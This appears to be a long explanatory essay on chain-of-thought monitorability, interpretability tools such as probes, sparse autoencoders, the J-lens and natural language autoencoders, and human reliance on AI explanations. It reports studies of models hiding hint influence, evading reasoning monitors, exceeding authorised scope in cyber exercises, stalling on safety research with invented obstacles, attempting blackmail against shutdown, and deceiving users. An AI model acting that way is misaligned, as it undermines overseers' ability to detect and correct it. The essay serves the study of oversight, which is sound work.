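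These tests establish that the text affected the answer, but not that the text includes the reason the model wrote it. Suppose an applicant's postcode makes a model more likely to refuse a loan, so it writes a severe paragraph about the applicant's debts, and that paragraph then leads it to write "refuse". The paragraph helped cause the refusal, but a loan officer reading it would learn nothing about the postcode. Zaman and Srivastava find that a hint can likewise influence a model's answer partly through reasoning that never mentions the hint.

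Their other argument is that an incomplete account should sometimes include the hint if the model gets enough attempts. For each question they generated 128 responses. Let n be the number that switched to the hinted answer and c the number of those whose reasoning mentions the hint. The chance that k responses drawn from the n include at least one mention is

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

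where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With the professor's hint, Google's gemma-3-4b-it reached about 0.9 at 16 responses, while the other two models stayed below 0.5. With hints in metadata or visual marks, extra responses made little difference. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise with the professor's hint as a sign of incompleteness, because more attempts would not help a model that never reports the hint.

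A score of 0.9 in 16 attempts means that at least one of the 16 chains of thought mentions the hint about 90% of the time. If every question were alike, a single chain of thought would mention it only about 13% of the time, since 1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.9. Zaman and Srivastava are right that leaving out the hint does not prove the rest of the reasoning false, but a loan officer who read one response would still see no mention of the hint in about 87% of cases.

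### From faithfulness to monitorability

Someone overseeing a deployed model usually needs to know something specific about its behaviour, such as whether a bank's model is relying on a postcode or whether a coding agent is cheating, rather than a full account of its computation. Monitorability is how well an observer can predict such a property from what the observer is shown. The observer, or monitor, is usually another language model, because there are too many chains of thought for people to read them all.

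Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, explain why OpenAI moved to this question. They consider complete faithfulness stricter than oversight requires and hard or even impossible to measure. For example, a model doing a long multiplication might leave out that 2 × 2 = 4. Its written reasoning would then not be fully faithful, but a monitor that can fill in the step could still follow it.

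Monitoring can fail because the text omits the relevant information or because the monitor cannot understand it. It can also succeed when the text is misleading. If a model writes "I'll blame the debts" and then gives that false account, the monitor still has the information it needs to detect the falsehood.

However, monitorability depends on the property being monitored and on the monitor. The same chain of thought might reveal cheating but conceal a bias. *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short* presents nine tasks in which the reasoning omits or misrepresents what drove the model's behaviour. Human reviewers and strong language models with carefully tuned instructions both often did no better than chance. The researchers deliberately looked for cases where reading fails, so the result is weak evidence of how common such cases are. But it is a good reason not to infer good behaviour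 from innocent-looking reasoning.

### Scoring a monitor

Guan and colleagues released part of the test suite behind OpenAI's paper *Monitoring Monitorability*, along with code for its score. The simple hint test ignores the possibility that a model gives the hinted answer for reasons other than the hint, and the score has to account for this.

Suppose a model picks option D in 50% of runs without a hint and in 80% with one. Of every 100 runs with the hint, 80 end in D. At most 50 of those would have done so anyway, so the hint must account for at least 30. As a share of the D answers, that is

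(80% − 50%) / 80% = 37.5%

Nobody can tell which of the 80 answers the hint produced, so the score measures only whether the monitor reports the hint's influence often enough. A monitor that flags 15% of the D answers reaches 0.4 of the 37.5% minimum (0.15 / 0.375). One that flags 37.5% or more gets the full score on this part.

The full score also accounts for false alarms, because otherwise a monitor could score well by flagging everything. It is the figure above multiplied by the share of innocent cases that the monitor does not flag. If that share is 90%, the monitor in the example scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.

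A monitor can easily get full marks when the hint is weak. If the hint raises the frequency of D from 50% to 51%, the minimum share is about 2%, and a monitor that flags one D answer in fifty meets it. The effect of a weak hint is also hard to distinguish from chance. With 30 runs in each condition and a true rate of 50% in both, the measured rate of D will be at least 13 points higher with the hint about one time in six.

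This problem caused a false warning at OpenAI. In a test of sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability), monitorability seemed to fall late in a model's training. Guan and colleagues found that the model had mostly stopped responding to the cue, so the monitor had little left to detect. They now use 60% of the runs to decide whether a cue has a real effect and compute the score from the other 40%. Under this rule, they no longer report a score for the later stages of that training.

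Even a well-measured score describes performance only on the tests used. An operator could run enough independent trials to put a statistical bound on a monitor's miss rate, but the bound would hold in deployment only if real cases resemble the tests.

### How training changes the reasoning

Developers improve a model's reasoning mainly through reinforcement learning, in which software rewards the model for good results, such as a correct answer or working code. If the reward also depended on the written reasoning, or chain of thought, the model could get a higher reward by leaving out anything that lowered its score. For example, a model penalized for mentioning that it was cheating could learn to keep cheating without mentioning it. OpenAI therefore aims not to grade the chain of thought during this training.

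OpenAI accidentally put pressure on the written reasoning of several models, up to GPT-5.4 mini, during training. It found no clear loss of monitorability in those models but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still expects monitorability to decline if the pressure is strong enough.

Rewarding only results does not make models disclose in their written reasoning what influenced their answers either. Young reports that when Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning in a setting where exploiting hints raised the reward, models came to use the hints more but mentioned them less than 2% of the time. Mentioning the hints earned no extra reward.

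In March 2026, a study that OpenAI took part in found that models were poor at shaping their written reasoning on request, an ability OpenAI calls controllability. A typical test asks a model to solve a genetics problem without writing the word "chromosome" in its reasoning. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* (2026) reports that most of the models tested succeeded less than 10% of the time. When told to avoid "XOR", GPT-5.2 used it repeatedly, wrote "Oops I wrote 'XOR' in analysis already", and then used it four more times. The finding gave developers some reassurance, because a model that cannot avoid one word seems unlikely to be able to keep a whole plan out of its reasoning.

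Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers cut controllability to less than a tenth of its earlier level, so more training of this kind seemed to make reasoning safer to rely on. OpenAI described models' reasoning at that point as generally easy to monitor but warned that this might not last.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Its system card, the developer's report on the model's abilities and safety tests, describes a "substantial decrease" in the monitorability of its reasoning, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* (2026). According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. Controllability has risen, with success rates for reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens of 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking,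 16.1% for Sol and 60.9% for Astra, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* (2026).

Astra could sometimes escape detection when OpenAI instructed it to conceal what it was doing. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and concluded that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a critical essay on the forum LessWrong, replies that written reasoning can help with a harmful task without looking harmful. For example, an agent planning to copy confidential files would benefit from writing down their sizes, and a monitor might see nothing wrong with the list.

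The loss is smaller for a monitor that also sees the model's actions, as OpenAI's monitors do in practice. The essay notes that monitors shown only actions work better on Astra than on earlier models, and quotes Korbak, then at OpenAI, as saying that monitors that see both still work reliably. But actions alone reveal little about sandbagging, because a poor result can come from lack of ability or lack of effort.

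OpenAI also calls Astra its most aligned model, meaning the one that best keeps to what its developers and users intend. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a test of whether a model exceeds its authorised scope when a task is difficult or impossible. Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and Astra in none. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour.

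The scope test is more persuasive than the count of flags because it directly measures what the models did. The number of flags also depends on what the monitor detects, so it could halve because a model misbehaves half as often or because the monitor catches half as much. A fall in monitorability makes the second explanation harder to dismiss, to the extent that the monitor relied on the reasoning.

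In simulated cybersecurity exercises run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Astra carried out a full attack on targets outside its assigned scope in 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for Sol, Financial Express reports. Such attacks were substantially less frequent when the instructions said that everything not listed was out of scope. The description "better aligned" therefore fits the results of OpenAI's tests but not this one. AISI also found that Astra often acknowledged the task's limits in its reasoning before going beyond them, so a monitor reading that reasoning could still have had warning.

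### Faults that the reasoning only hints at

In August 2026, some OpenAI researchers first noticed that Astra stalled on safety research, adding unnecessary conditions or reporting obstacles that did not exist. This fault gives a better idea of what reading the reasoning can miss in ordinary use. *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, describes the investigation that followed.

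OpenAI built pairs of programming tasks that differed only in names, comments and documentation, so that one version looked like AI safety research and the other like AI capabilities research. Astra completed 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme in the safety version and 16% in the capabilities version. Sol did about equally well on both.

The investigators then removed groups of runs to see which of them accounted for the difference:

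| Runs included | Gap between the two versions |
|---|---|
| all | 6 points |
| without open refusals | 5 points |
| also without reasoning that states an intention to withhold help covertly | 4.7 points |
| also without reasoning that contains even a brief ethical concern | 0.75 points |

A monitor that flagged only stated plans to hold back would have accounted for just 0.3 of the 5 points left after open refusals. One that flagged any ethical concern would have accounted for nearly all of them, but with many false alarms. In OpenAI's records of employees' requests for safety research, 7.9% of the reasoning contained such a concern, while an explicit decision to withhold help without telling the user appeared in 0.25% of tasks, so the broader monitor would raise roughly 30 alarms for every explicit case.

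The concerns may not have caused the poor work, since the tasks that prompted them might have differed in other ways. OpenAI's leading explanation is excessive caution. OpenAI found no evidence in the reasoning that Astra was strategically obstructing safety research, but could not rule out motives the model had not written down. Written reasoning can show that something is associated with a fault without showing why the fault occurred.

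### Why did Astra become harder to monitor?

OpenAI and its critics disagree about the cause. The argument began with The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* (2026), which reported that a technique used to improve the model also made it reveal less of its thinking. The technique, called recurrent depth, sends the text through the same layers more than once before the model produces a token. Engineers call a model built this way a looped model.

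The technique weakens the reason for expecting plans to appear in writing. If a model with 100 layers runs all of them twice, it can carry out up to 200 steps in sequence before it writes anything. With enough loops, a model could reason at length in its activations, which nobody can simply read. But Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the depth of computation in the company's current models was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Several critics who had feared something much more drastic welcomed that figure.

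Korbak attributed the decline to a jump in intelligence, not to the architecture or direct pressure on the reasoning. Across a few generations of models, he said, controllability was strongly correlated with how well a model performs when it writes no reasoning. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) lists several contributing factors: models have become better at manipulating their own reasoning, improved pre-training lets them do more without writing, and their reasoning is increasingly mixed with messages to people and other systems, messages that developers do have to supervise.

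*Astra Is Hard to Monitor* accepts that capability explains much of the decline but argues that the decline is too large for capability to explain all of it. AISI estimated that Astra, without written reasoning, could do mathematics that takes a person about 30 minutes. The essay gives five to nine minutes as the expected figure for a model of Astra's general ability. AISI warned that its estimate might be inflated because test questions may have been in the training data. The essay also points out that controllability rose during Astra's reinforcement learning, whereas it had fallen in earlier models. It suggests several other possible causes, including pre-training data that now contains many descriptions of laboratories monitoring their models, and accidental pressure on the reasoning.

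A correlation across a few generations is not enough to tell which of these explanations is right, because each new model differs from the last in ability, architecture and training. Separating them takes experiments that vary one factor and hold the rest fixed. The change in direction during reinforcement learning is the critics' best evidence. It suggests that something about the training changed or that training affects more capable models differently, and in either case "more intelligence" is an incomplete explanation.

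Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two other safety researchers around the start of October, after they had raised concerns about whether models' reasoning would stay readable. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. The researchers dispute this account.

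In November OpenAI published a broader investigation, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), with both Korbak and Pachocki among its authors. It examines two indirect measures of monitorability, how well a model reasons without writing and how well it can control what it writes. Models with lower perplexity after pre-training, meaning less uncertainty about the next token, reason better without writing. Some changes of architecture also improve unwritten reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on data generated by other models can increase models' control over what they write.

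The link with perplexity supports Korbak's view that better models become harder to monitor even if nobody intends it. But the study also makes it credible that architecture and training contributed, as the critics had argued. A general association doesn't show how much each factor contributed to Astra's decline.

OpenAI calls both measures imperfect stand-ins for monitorability. In some tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors, according to a summary by the business magazine Inc. Russia. The magazine also reports that a smaller model that reasons at length can sometimes match a stronger model that writes little, and is easier to monitor. But the long reasoning takes more computation, which could be a substantial cost for a company that answers millions of requests.

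The trend has continued. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a November post by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI as finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading reasoning monitors in some tests. Outsiders have limited means of tracking such changes. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes four indicators that developers should publish, and finds that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publishes all four. OpenAI says it is trying to reverse the trend and is investigating monitors that read a model's activations instead of its words.

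## What can be learned from inside the model?

A monitor that reads a model's activations does not rely on the text the model writes. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers for each token, often several thousand, which the next layer takes as input. Researchers call this list an activation vector and treat it as a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions. Anyone who runs the model can record these vectors with little extra computation, but no programmer decided what each number stands for.

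Researchers can read a vector to find out what information the model holds at that point, or they can change its numbers and let the model continue. Reading can show that some information is present, but researchers generally have to change the vector to find out whether the model uses that information.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that answers one question from the activations, for example whether a user is asking for help with a cyberattack. Its trainers collect prompts, label each one as an attack or harmless, and record the model's activations on them. For the simplest kind, a linear probe, training then finds a list of weights w and a constant b such that

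p = σ( b + (1/n) Σⱼ w · xⱼ )

is close to 1 for attacks and close to 0 for everything else. Here xⱼ is the vector for the j-th of n tokens, w · xⱼ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The operator picks a threshold, and the probe flags any prompt that scores above it.

Probes need almost no extra computation because the model has already computed the activations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on an open model with 27 billion weights takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate monitoring model with 4 billion weights.

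When probes fail, it is usually on data unlike their training data. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect cyberattack requests sent to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and made every test set differ from the training data in some way. They compared a simple linear probe, a more elaborate probe of their own, and Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to act as a monitor.

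| | Linear probe | Elaborate probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed: short attacks | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed: attacks inside very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed: attacks spread over several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Missed: attacks using known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Missed: attacks rewritten as stories | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| False alarms: ordinary coding requests | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
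| False alarms: harmless security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |

The linear probe does so badly on long prompts because its formula averages the token scores. Suppose each of 100 attack tokens scores +6, each harmless token scores −2, and b is zero. In a prompt of 200 tokens the average is +2, which gives an attack probability of 88%. If the same attack appears in a prompt of 10,000 tokens, the average falls to −1.92 and the probability to 13%. The elaborate probe scores short windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest score, so padding doesn't dilute the attack. But keeping the highest score can also cause false alarms, because a long harmless prompt contains many windows and any one of them might look like an attack. A linear probe that used the peak of a running average missed only 1.7% of the long attacks but also flagged 13.6% of long harmless prompts.

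Kramár and colleagues recommend using the probe for clear cases and passing uncertain ones to a language model. This combination cost about a fiftieth as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash alone and made fewer weighted errors, although the error bars are wide. Google has since put probes into the public versions of Gemini. But the percentages in the table come from test prompts, and the researchers say their methods do little to reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor.

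Anthropic has published figures from a system that Cunningham and colleagues ran on live traffic alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. A linear probe scored every exchange for signs that someone was seeking help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and sent about 5.5% of the traffic to a second classifier. The system decided those cases using a weighted average of the two scores, and flagged 0.05% of all queries for refusal. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the system adds roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.0, compared with 23.7% for the first version.

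A flag rate doesn't show how many attacks got through, because nobody knows how many there were in the traffic. Anthropic relied on hired attackers to find misses. They made about 198,000 attempts over 1,736 hours and found one serious vulnerability. This is a good result, but it doesn't put a statistical bound on the miss rate, because future attackers may use other methods and can reuse any weakness they find.

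### Sparse autoencoders

Someone has to think of a question before training a probe, whereas a sparse autoencoder starts without one. It rests on the idea that a model stores far more concepts than a vector has entries, by giving each concept its own direction and using only a few at a time. The autoencoder is a small network that learns a dictionary of such directions, called features, from a large collection of recorded activations. It rewrites each vector as

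x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where the d's are directions from the dictionary and the f's are their strengths, nearly all of them zero. Training makes the sum match the original vector as closely as possible while keeping the number of active features small.

For a token in a loan application, the output is a short list of numbered features with their strengths. A person or another language model then reads the passages in which a feature is strongest and proposes a label, such as "personal debt". Labelling is the weak step. The usual check is whether the label predicts where the feature will be active, but *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that this check cannot distinguish a label for what the feature does from a label for something correlated with it. If most of the indebted applicants in the sample lived in one town, a feature for the town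 could be labelled "personal debt" and still pass the check.

The dictionary captures a great deal, but it also leaves things out. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao et al., OpenAI, 2024) describes a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4. When GPT-4 ran on activations reconstructed from those features, it predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's training compute. In 2025 an interpretability team at Google DeepMind reported that classifiers built on such features were worse than plain linear probes at detecting harmful requests unlike those in training, and the team moved much of its effort elsewhere.

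### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph is meant to show which active features led to the model's answer to one prompt, which a list of those features does not show. To make one, researchers replace parts of the model with a stand-in built from features, run the prompt, and calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the final token. They then discard the small contributions, which leaves a diagram that runs from the words of the prompt to the answer.

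*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., Anthropic, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered Austin, and the graph showed a path from "Dallas" through features for Texas. When the researchers swapped in features for California, the model answered Sacramento. For 36 + 59, the graph showed one path estimating the rough size of the sum and another working out the last digit. But when asked how it had got 95, the model described the standard school procedure of adding the ones and carrying the 1. The graph is evidence that this explanation, though plausible, was not faithful to how the model computed the sum.

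The team got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts it tried, and said that even these explanations covered a small fraction of the mechanisms at work. In a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (2025), the stand-in chose the same next token as the real model about half the time. The graphs therefore include "error nodes", which represent whatever the features did not capture and are themselves unexplained. A bank could use a graph to investigate one puzzling refusal, but could not expect to have one for every refusal, because a single graph can take a specialist hours to interpret.

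### Words the model is ready to say

Some newer methods turn an activation directly into words. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, produces a ranked list of them. The method asks how a small push to the activation at one layer would change the model's final layer, at that token and at every later one. A table of such effects is called a Jacobian. The researchers compute it over 1,000 prompts and average the results, so that what remains is a general tendency to say a word and not the use of that word in one context. For an activation h at layer ℓ, the list is

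lens(h) = softmax( W · norm( Jₗ h ) )

where Jₗ is the averaged table, norm rescales the result, W is the model's own map from the final layer to scores for every token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

In one test, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to silently work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about an old painting. Partway through the sentence, the lens gave "arithmetic" in the earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven". None of this appeared in the output, so a monitor reading the text would have missed the calculation.

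Gurnee and colleagues also measured how much of the model the lens covers. They defined the J-space as the part of each activation that a combination of up to about 25 lens words can express. It never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations, but it affected the model's answers far more than that share suggests. The researchers asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and split the vector for a different item into its J-space part, about 6–7% of the variance, and the remainder. Swapping in the J-space part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. When the researchers suppressed the J-space, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. The J-space appears to hold much of what the model can report and reason with flexibly.

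The lens can name only concepts that fit in one token, so "prompt injection" (text planted in a document to hijack a model) comes out as two separate words. It also does not show how words relate, so a list containing "refuse", "debt" and "postcode" leaves unclear whether debt or postcode drove the refusal. Readings from the first third of the layers are mostly noise, and some from later layers cannot be interpreted. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) extends the approach to longer phrases, and *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026) applies it to groups of agents.

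### Whole sentences

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for describing activations in full prose. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models. The first receives an activation and writes a description of it. The second receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the first model when the second comes close, so the description has to carry information about the activation. The trained pairs score 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 is a perfect reconstruction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation. At 0.7, the squared error is still 30% of what that guess would give.

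This training does not require the sentences to be true. Given a text about a royal dynasty, an NLA might name a king whom the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that these invented details usually fit the text's theme, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs across neighbouring tokens.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested this weakness directly on one published NLA. The judge was the NLA's own second model, which should make the test easier to pass. A true account of an activation scored higher than accounts of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It scored higher than an equally fluent account with a single false claim only 60.2% of the time, with 35 comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 points, so the result is hard to distinguish from chance. Anyone could check these false claims against the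 conversation. The claims that matter most for monitoring, such as those about what the model intends, can't be checked against a transcript and may well be harder to judge. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different training signal that slows the growth of invented details.

An NLA's description can contain information that is not in the transcript, which answers another objection, that the describing model may only be guessing the nearby text and repeating it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports an experiment with three copies of a model, each fine-tuned to hint at a different secret word without ever saying it. All three received identical text, yet the NLA gave three different descriptions, so the differences could not have come from the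 text. The NLA had not been retrained for the copies, which matters to a company that keeps updating its model. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) also found that NLAs still work on lightly fine-tuned versions of a model, with a noticeable loss only for the largest model tested.

A related tool, the activation oracle, answers questions about an activation, such as "is the model confident in this statement?" *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) lists invented and vague answers among the tool's problems. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) suggests asking the same question twenty times and using the level of agreement among the free-text answers as the measure of confidence. Sometimes asking the original model follow-up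 questions is enough. In an informal trial described in *Activation Oracles* (2025), this worked about as well as using an oracle, which identified two of three factual errors in a description of a film.

### Steering

Steering turns a direction into a control. An operator takes a vector v that stands for some concept and adds it to the activations as the model runs:

h → h + αv

where α sets the strength. A negative α weakens the concept. Too small a value does nothing, and too large a value tends to produce nonsense.

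Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered Claude Opus 4.6 as it completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Their NLA's description of the model's activations suggested that the model was already planning to end on "rabbit". They changed the rabbit words in the description to mouse words, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. When the steering was strong enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but it succeeded only about half the time. Some of the resulting lines were odd, such as one that described a hunger like "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

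In *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark of methods for making a model write about a given concept, prompting performed best, followed by fine-tuning, with steering by sparse-autoencoder features well behind. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that the benchmark underestimated the features because it chose and labelled them badly. In their tests, steering came close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute, when the features were selected with a supervised method. Even so, a bank that wants its chatbot to mention the one-hour limit on cancelling transfers should start by putting the limit in the instructions. Steering is more useful for testing explanations, because an investigator can weaken a suspected cause and see whether the behaviour changes.

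### Audits before release

Anthropic used NLAs this way while checking Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. One such prompt mentioned vodka, which might have explained the Russian, but the model still answered in Russian when the investigators changed the drink to champagne. The NLA descriptions suggested that the model was persistently representing the user as a Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to search the training data, where they found prompts that had been translated into English but paired with answers left in the original language. The NLA descriptions therefore helped them trace what had looked like an odd reaction to one prompt to a fault in the training data, which they could confirm without relying on the NLAs.

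The same audit found that the model sometimes suspected a test without saying so. Gurnee and colleagues studied the effect of such suspicion in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had already been released. In a simulated office, the model learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. It never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, but the J-lens gave words such as "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt. After the researchers removed the directions for these and similar words, the model called the situation a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (7%).

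If the original 180 runs had been independent, the rule of three would have put the blackmail rate below 1.7%, but only for a model that could tell it was being tested. The 7% is not an estimate of the rate in real use either, because removing a set of directions may disturb the model in other ways. Even with those directions removed, the model still refused in most runs. The experiment gives a developer a reason to question the clean result, which no number of further runs of the same test would have done.

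### Reliable assurance or one layer among several?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that researchers might eventually examine a model as doctors examine a patient with an MRI scan, and set a goal of reliably detecting most problems in models by 2027. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, responded to such hopes in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He expects interpretability tools to remain useful but error-prone, and doubts that any other current approach will do better alone. In his view, developers should combine these tools with behavioural tests and other monitors, so that one may catch what another misses.

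Researchers disagree less about what the tools can find than about how much assurance a clean scan would provide. To call a scan reliable, a developer needs to know how often it misses faults. Measuring that requires models with known faults, so researchers plant them. In one model trained to exploit errors in its reward model, the J-lens gave "reward" and "bias" on ordinary prompts. Auditing agents equipped with NLAs also traced the cause of a planted fault more successfully than agents without them. But planted faults may be easier to find than faults that arise on their own, so a detection rate measured on planted faults may not hold for the others.

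The evidence so far fits Nanda's position better. Researchers can discover things like the Russian answers and the silent suspicion of tests with a tool that still misses a great deal. Cunningham and colleagues also found direct evidence that layering monitors helps. Their probe's scores on attempted attacks were less correlated with an outside classifier's scores than two outside classifiers' scores were with each other, and combining the probe with a classifier worked better than using either alone. If two monitors each miss 10% of attacks, together they miss 1% when their misses are independent and up to 10% when their misses coincide. An operator has to measure the overlap to know which figure is closer.

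### Why finding one cause does not rule out another

In the bank example, the model advises refusing a loan. An investigator finds a feature that represents debt, weakens it, and sees the advice change to approval, which shows that debt was a cause. But the model might add 0.5 for the applicant's debts and 0.3 for the postcode, and refuse at any total above 0.6. Removing either one would then reverse the advice, so the test on debt doesn't show whether the postcode was also a cause. If the model instead refuses whenever either factor is present, the postcode would still trigger a refusal after debt was weakened, and the investigator might wrongly conclude that debt was not a cause.

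Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when someone interrupted a task. In role-plays with a hidden instruction to deceive the user, this training cut the model's deception score from 0.38 to 0.05, although nobody asked it to reflect. The J-lens showed new words about ethics after training, so the team removed 63 of the corresponding directions from both the original and the trained model. The original model's score rose to 0.48 and the trained model's to 0.23. The directions explained part of the training's effect, but about three-quarters of the gap between the models remained, and the team had not identified its cause.

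A tool can also miss something that influences a model's output. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to continue a passage set in the past, it used the right tense, but the word "past" appeared in the lens only when they asked when the events took place. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes similar blind spots for particular concepts in activation oracles. A postcode could likewise influence a loan model without the word turning up in a search of the model's activations.

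## Do explanations help people catch wrong outputs?

Even an explanation that named every factor behind a model's advice would help a bank only if its loan officers made better decisions after reading it. To test this, researchers have to measure how often people accept wrong outputs (over-reliance) and reject right ones (under-reliance). Asking people how much they trust a system measures neither, because someone who trusts it completely will accept all its errors.

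### More correct decisions, more errors let through

Suppose a model's advice is right 80% of the time. Without explanations, a loan officer accepts 80% of the right advice and 40% of the wrong advice. With explanations, those figures rise to 90% and 60%. For 100 pieces of advice, the results are:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 64 | 72 |
| Right advice rejected (under-reliance) | 16 | 8 |
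| Wrong advice accepted (over-reliance) | 8 | 12 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 12 | 8 |
| Correct decisions | 76 | 80 |

The officer makes more correct decisions with explanations but also lets through 50% more errors. Explanations make the officer more likely to accept any advice, right or wrong, which raises the number of correct decisions because most of the advice is right. Accepting all 100 pieces of advice unread would also give 80 correct decisions. If the model were right only half the time and the acceptance rates stayed the same, explanations would reduce the officer's correct decisions from 70 to 65.

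These explanations prevent eight wrongful rejections but lead to four more accepted errors, so the bank should want them only if an accepted error does less than twice as much harm as a wrongful rejection. That may be true of film recommendations but probably not of drug doses.

### Findings from earlier systems

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) found a similar pattern before chatbots became common. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, they asked crowdworkers to judge whether reviews of beer and books were positive, and to answer logic questions from the US law-school entrance test. About 100 people took part in each version of each task. An AI system recommended an answer and showed its confidence. Some versions also included an explanation of the recommendation, in the form of highlighted phrases or short arguments.

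On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI system 84%. People who saw its recommendation and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw an explanation reached 88%. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on any of the three tasks. But on the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the recommended answer lowered people's accuracy when the recommendation was wrong. This didn't happen on the book reviews, possibly because most people could see the system's mistakes there without help.

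Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, ran a similar test with ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5. Eighty crowdworkers, split into groups with different kinds of help, each judged 20 claims written to be hard to verify. People with no help judged 59% of the claims correctly, while those who read ChatGPT's explanations judged 74% correctly. People who read Wikipedia passages were about as accurate (73%) but took 2.53 minutes per claim, compared with 1.01 minutes for those who read the explanations.

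The averages don't show how much readers' accuracy depended on whether ChatGPT's explanation was right. Readers were right 87% of the time when the explanation reached the right verdict, but only 35% of the time when it reached the wrong one, which was worse than people with no help (49%) or with the passages (54%). They also spent about as long on the wrong explanations as on the right ones.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combination did better on tasks where people outperformed the AI and worse on tasks where the AI outperformed them. A reviewer who is worse than the model at a task may therefore add more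 mistakes than they remove.

### Tests with newer language models

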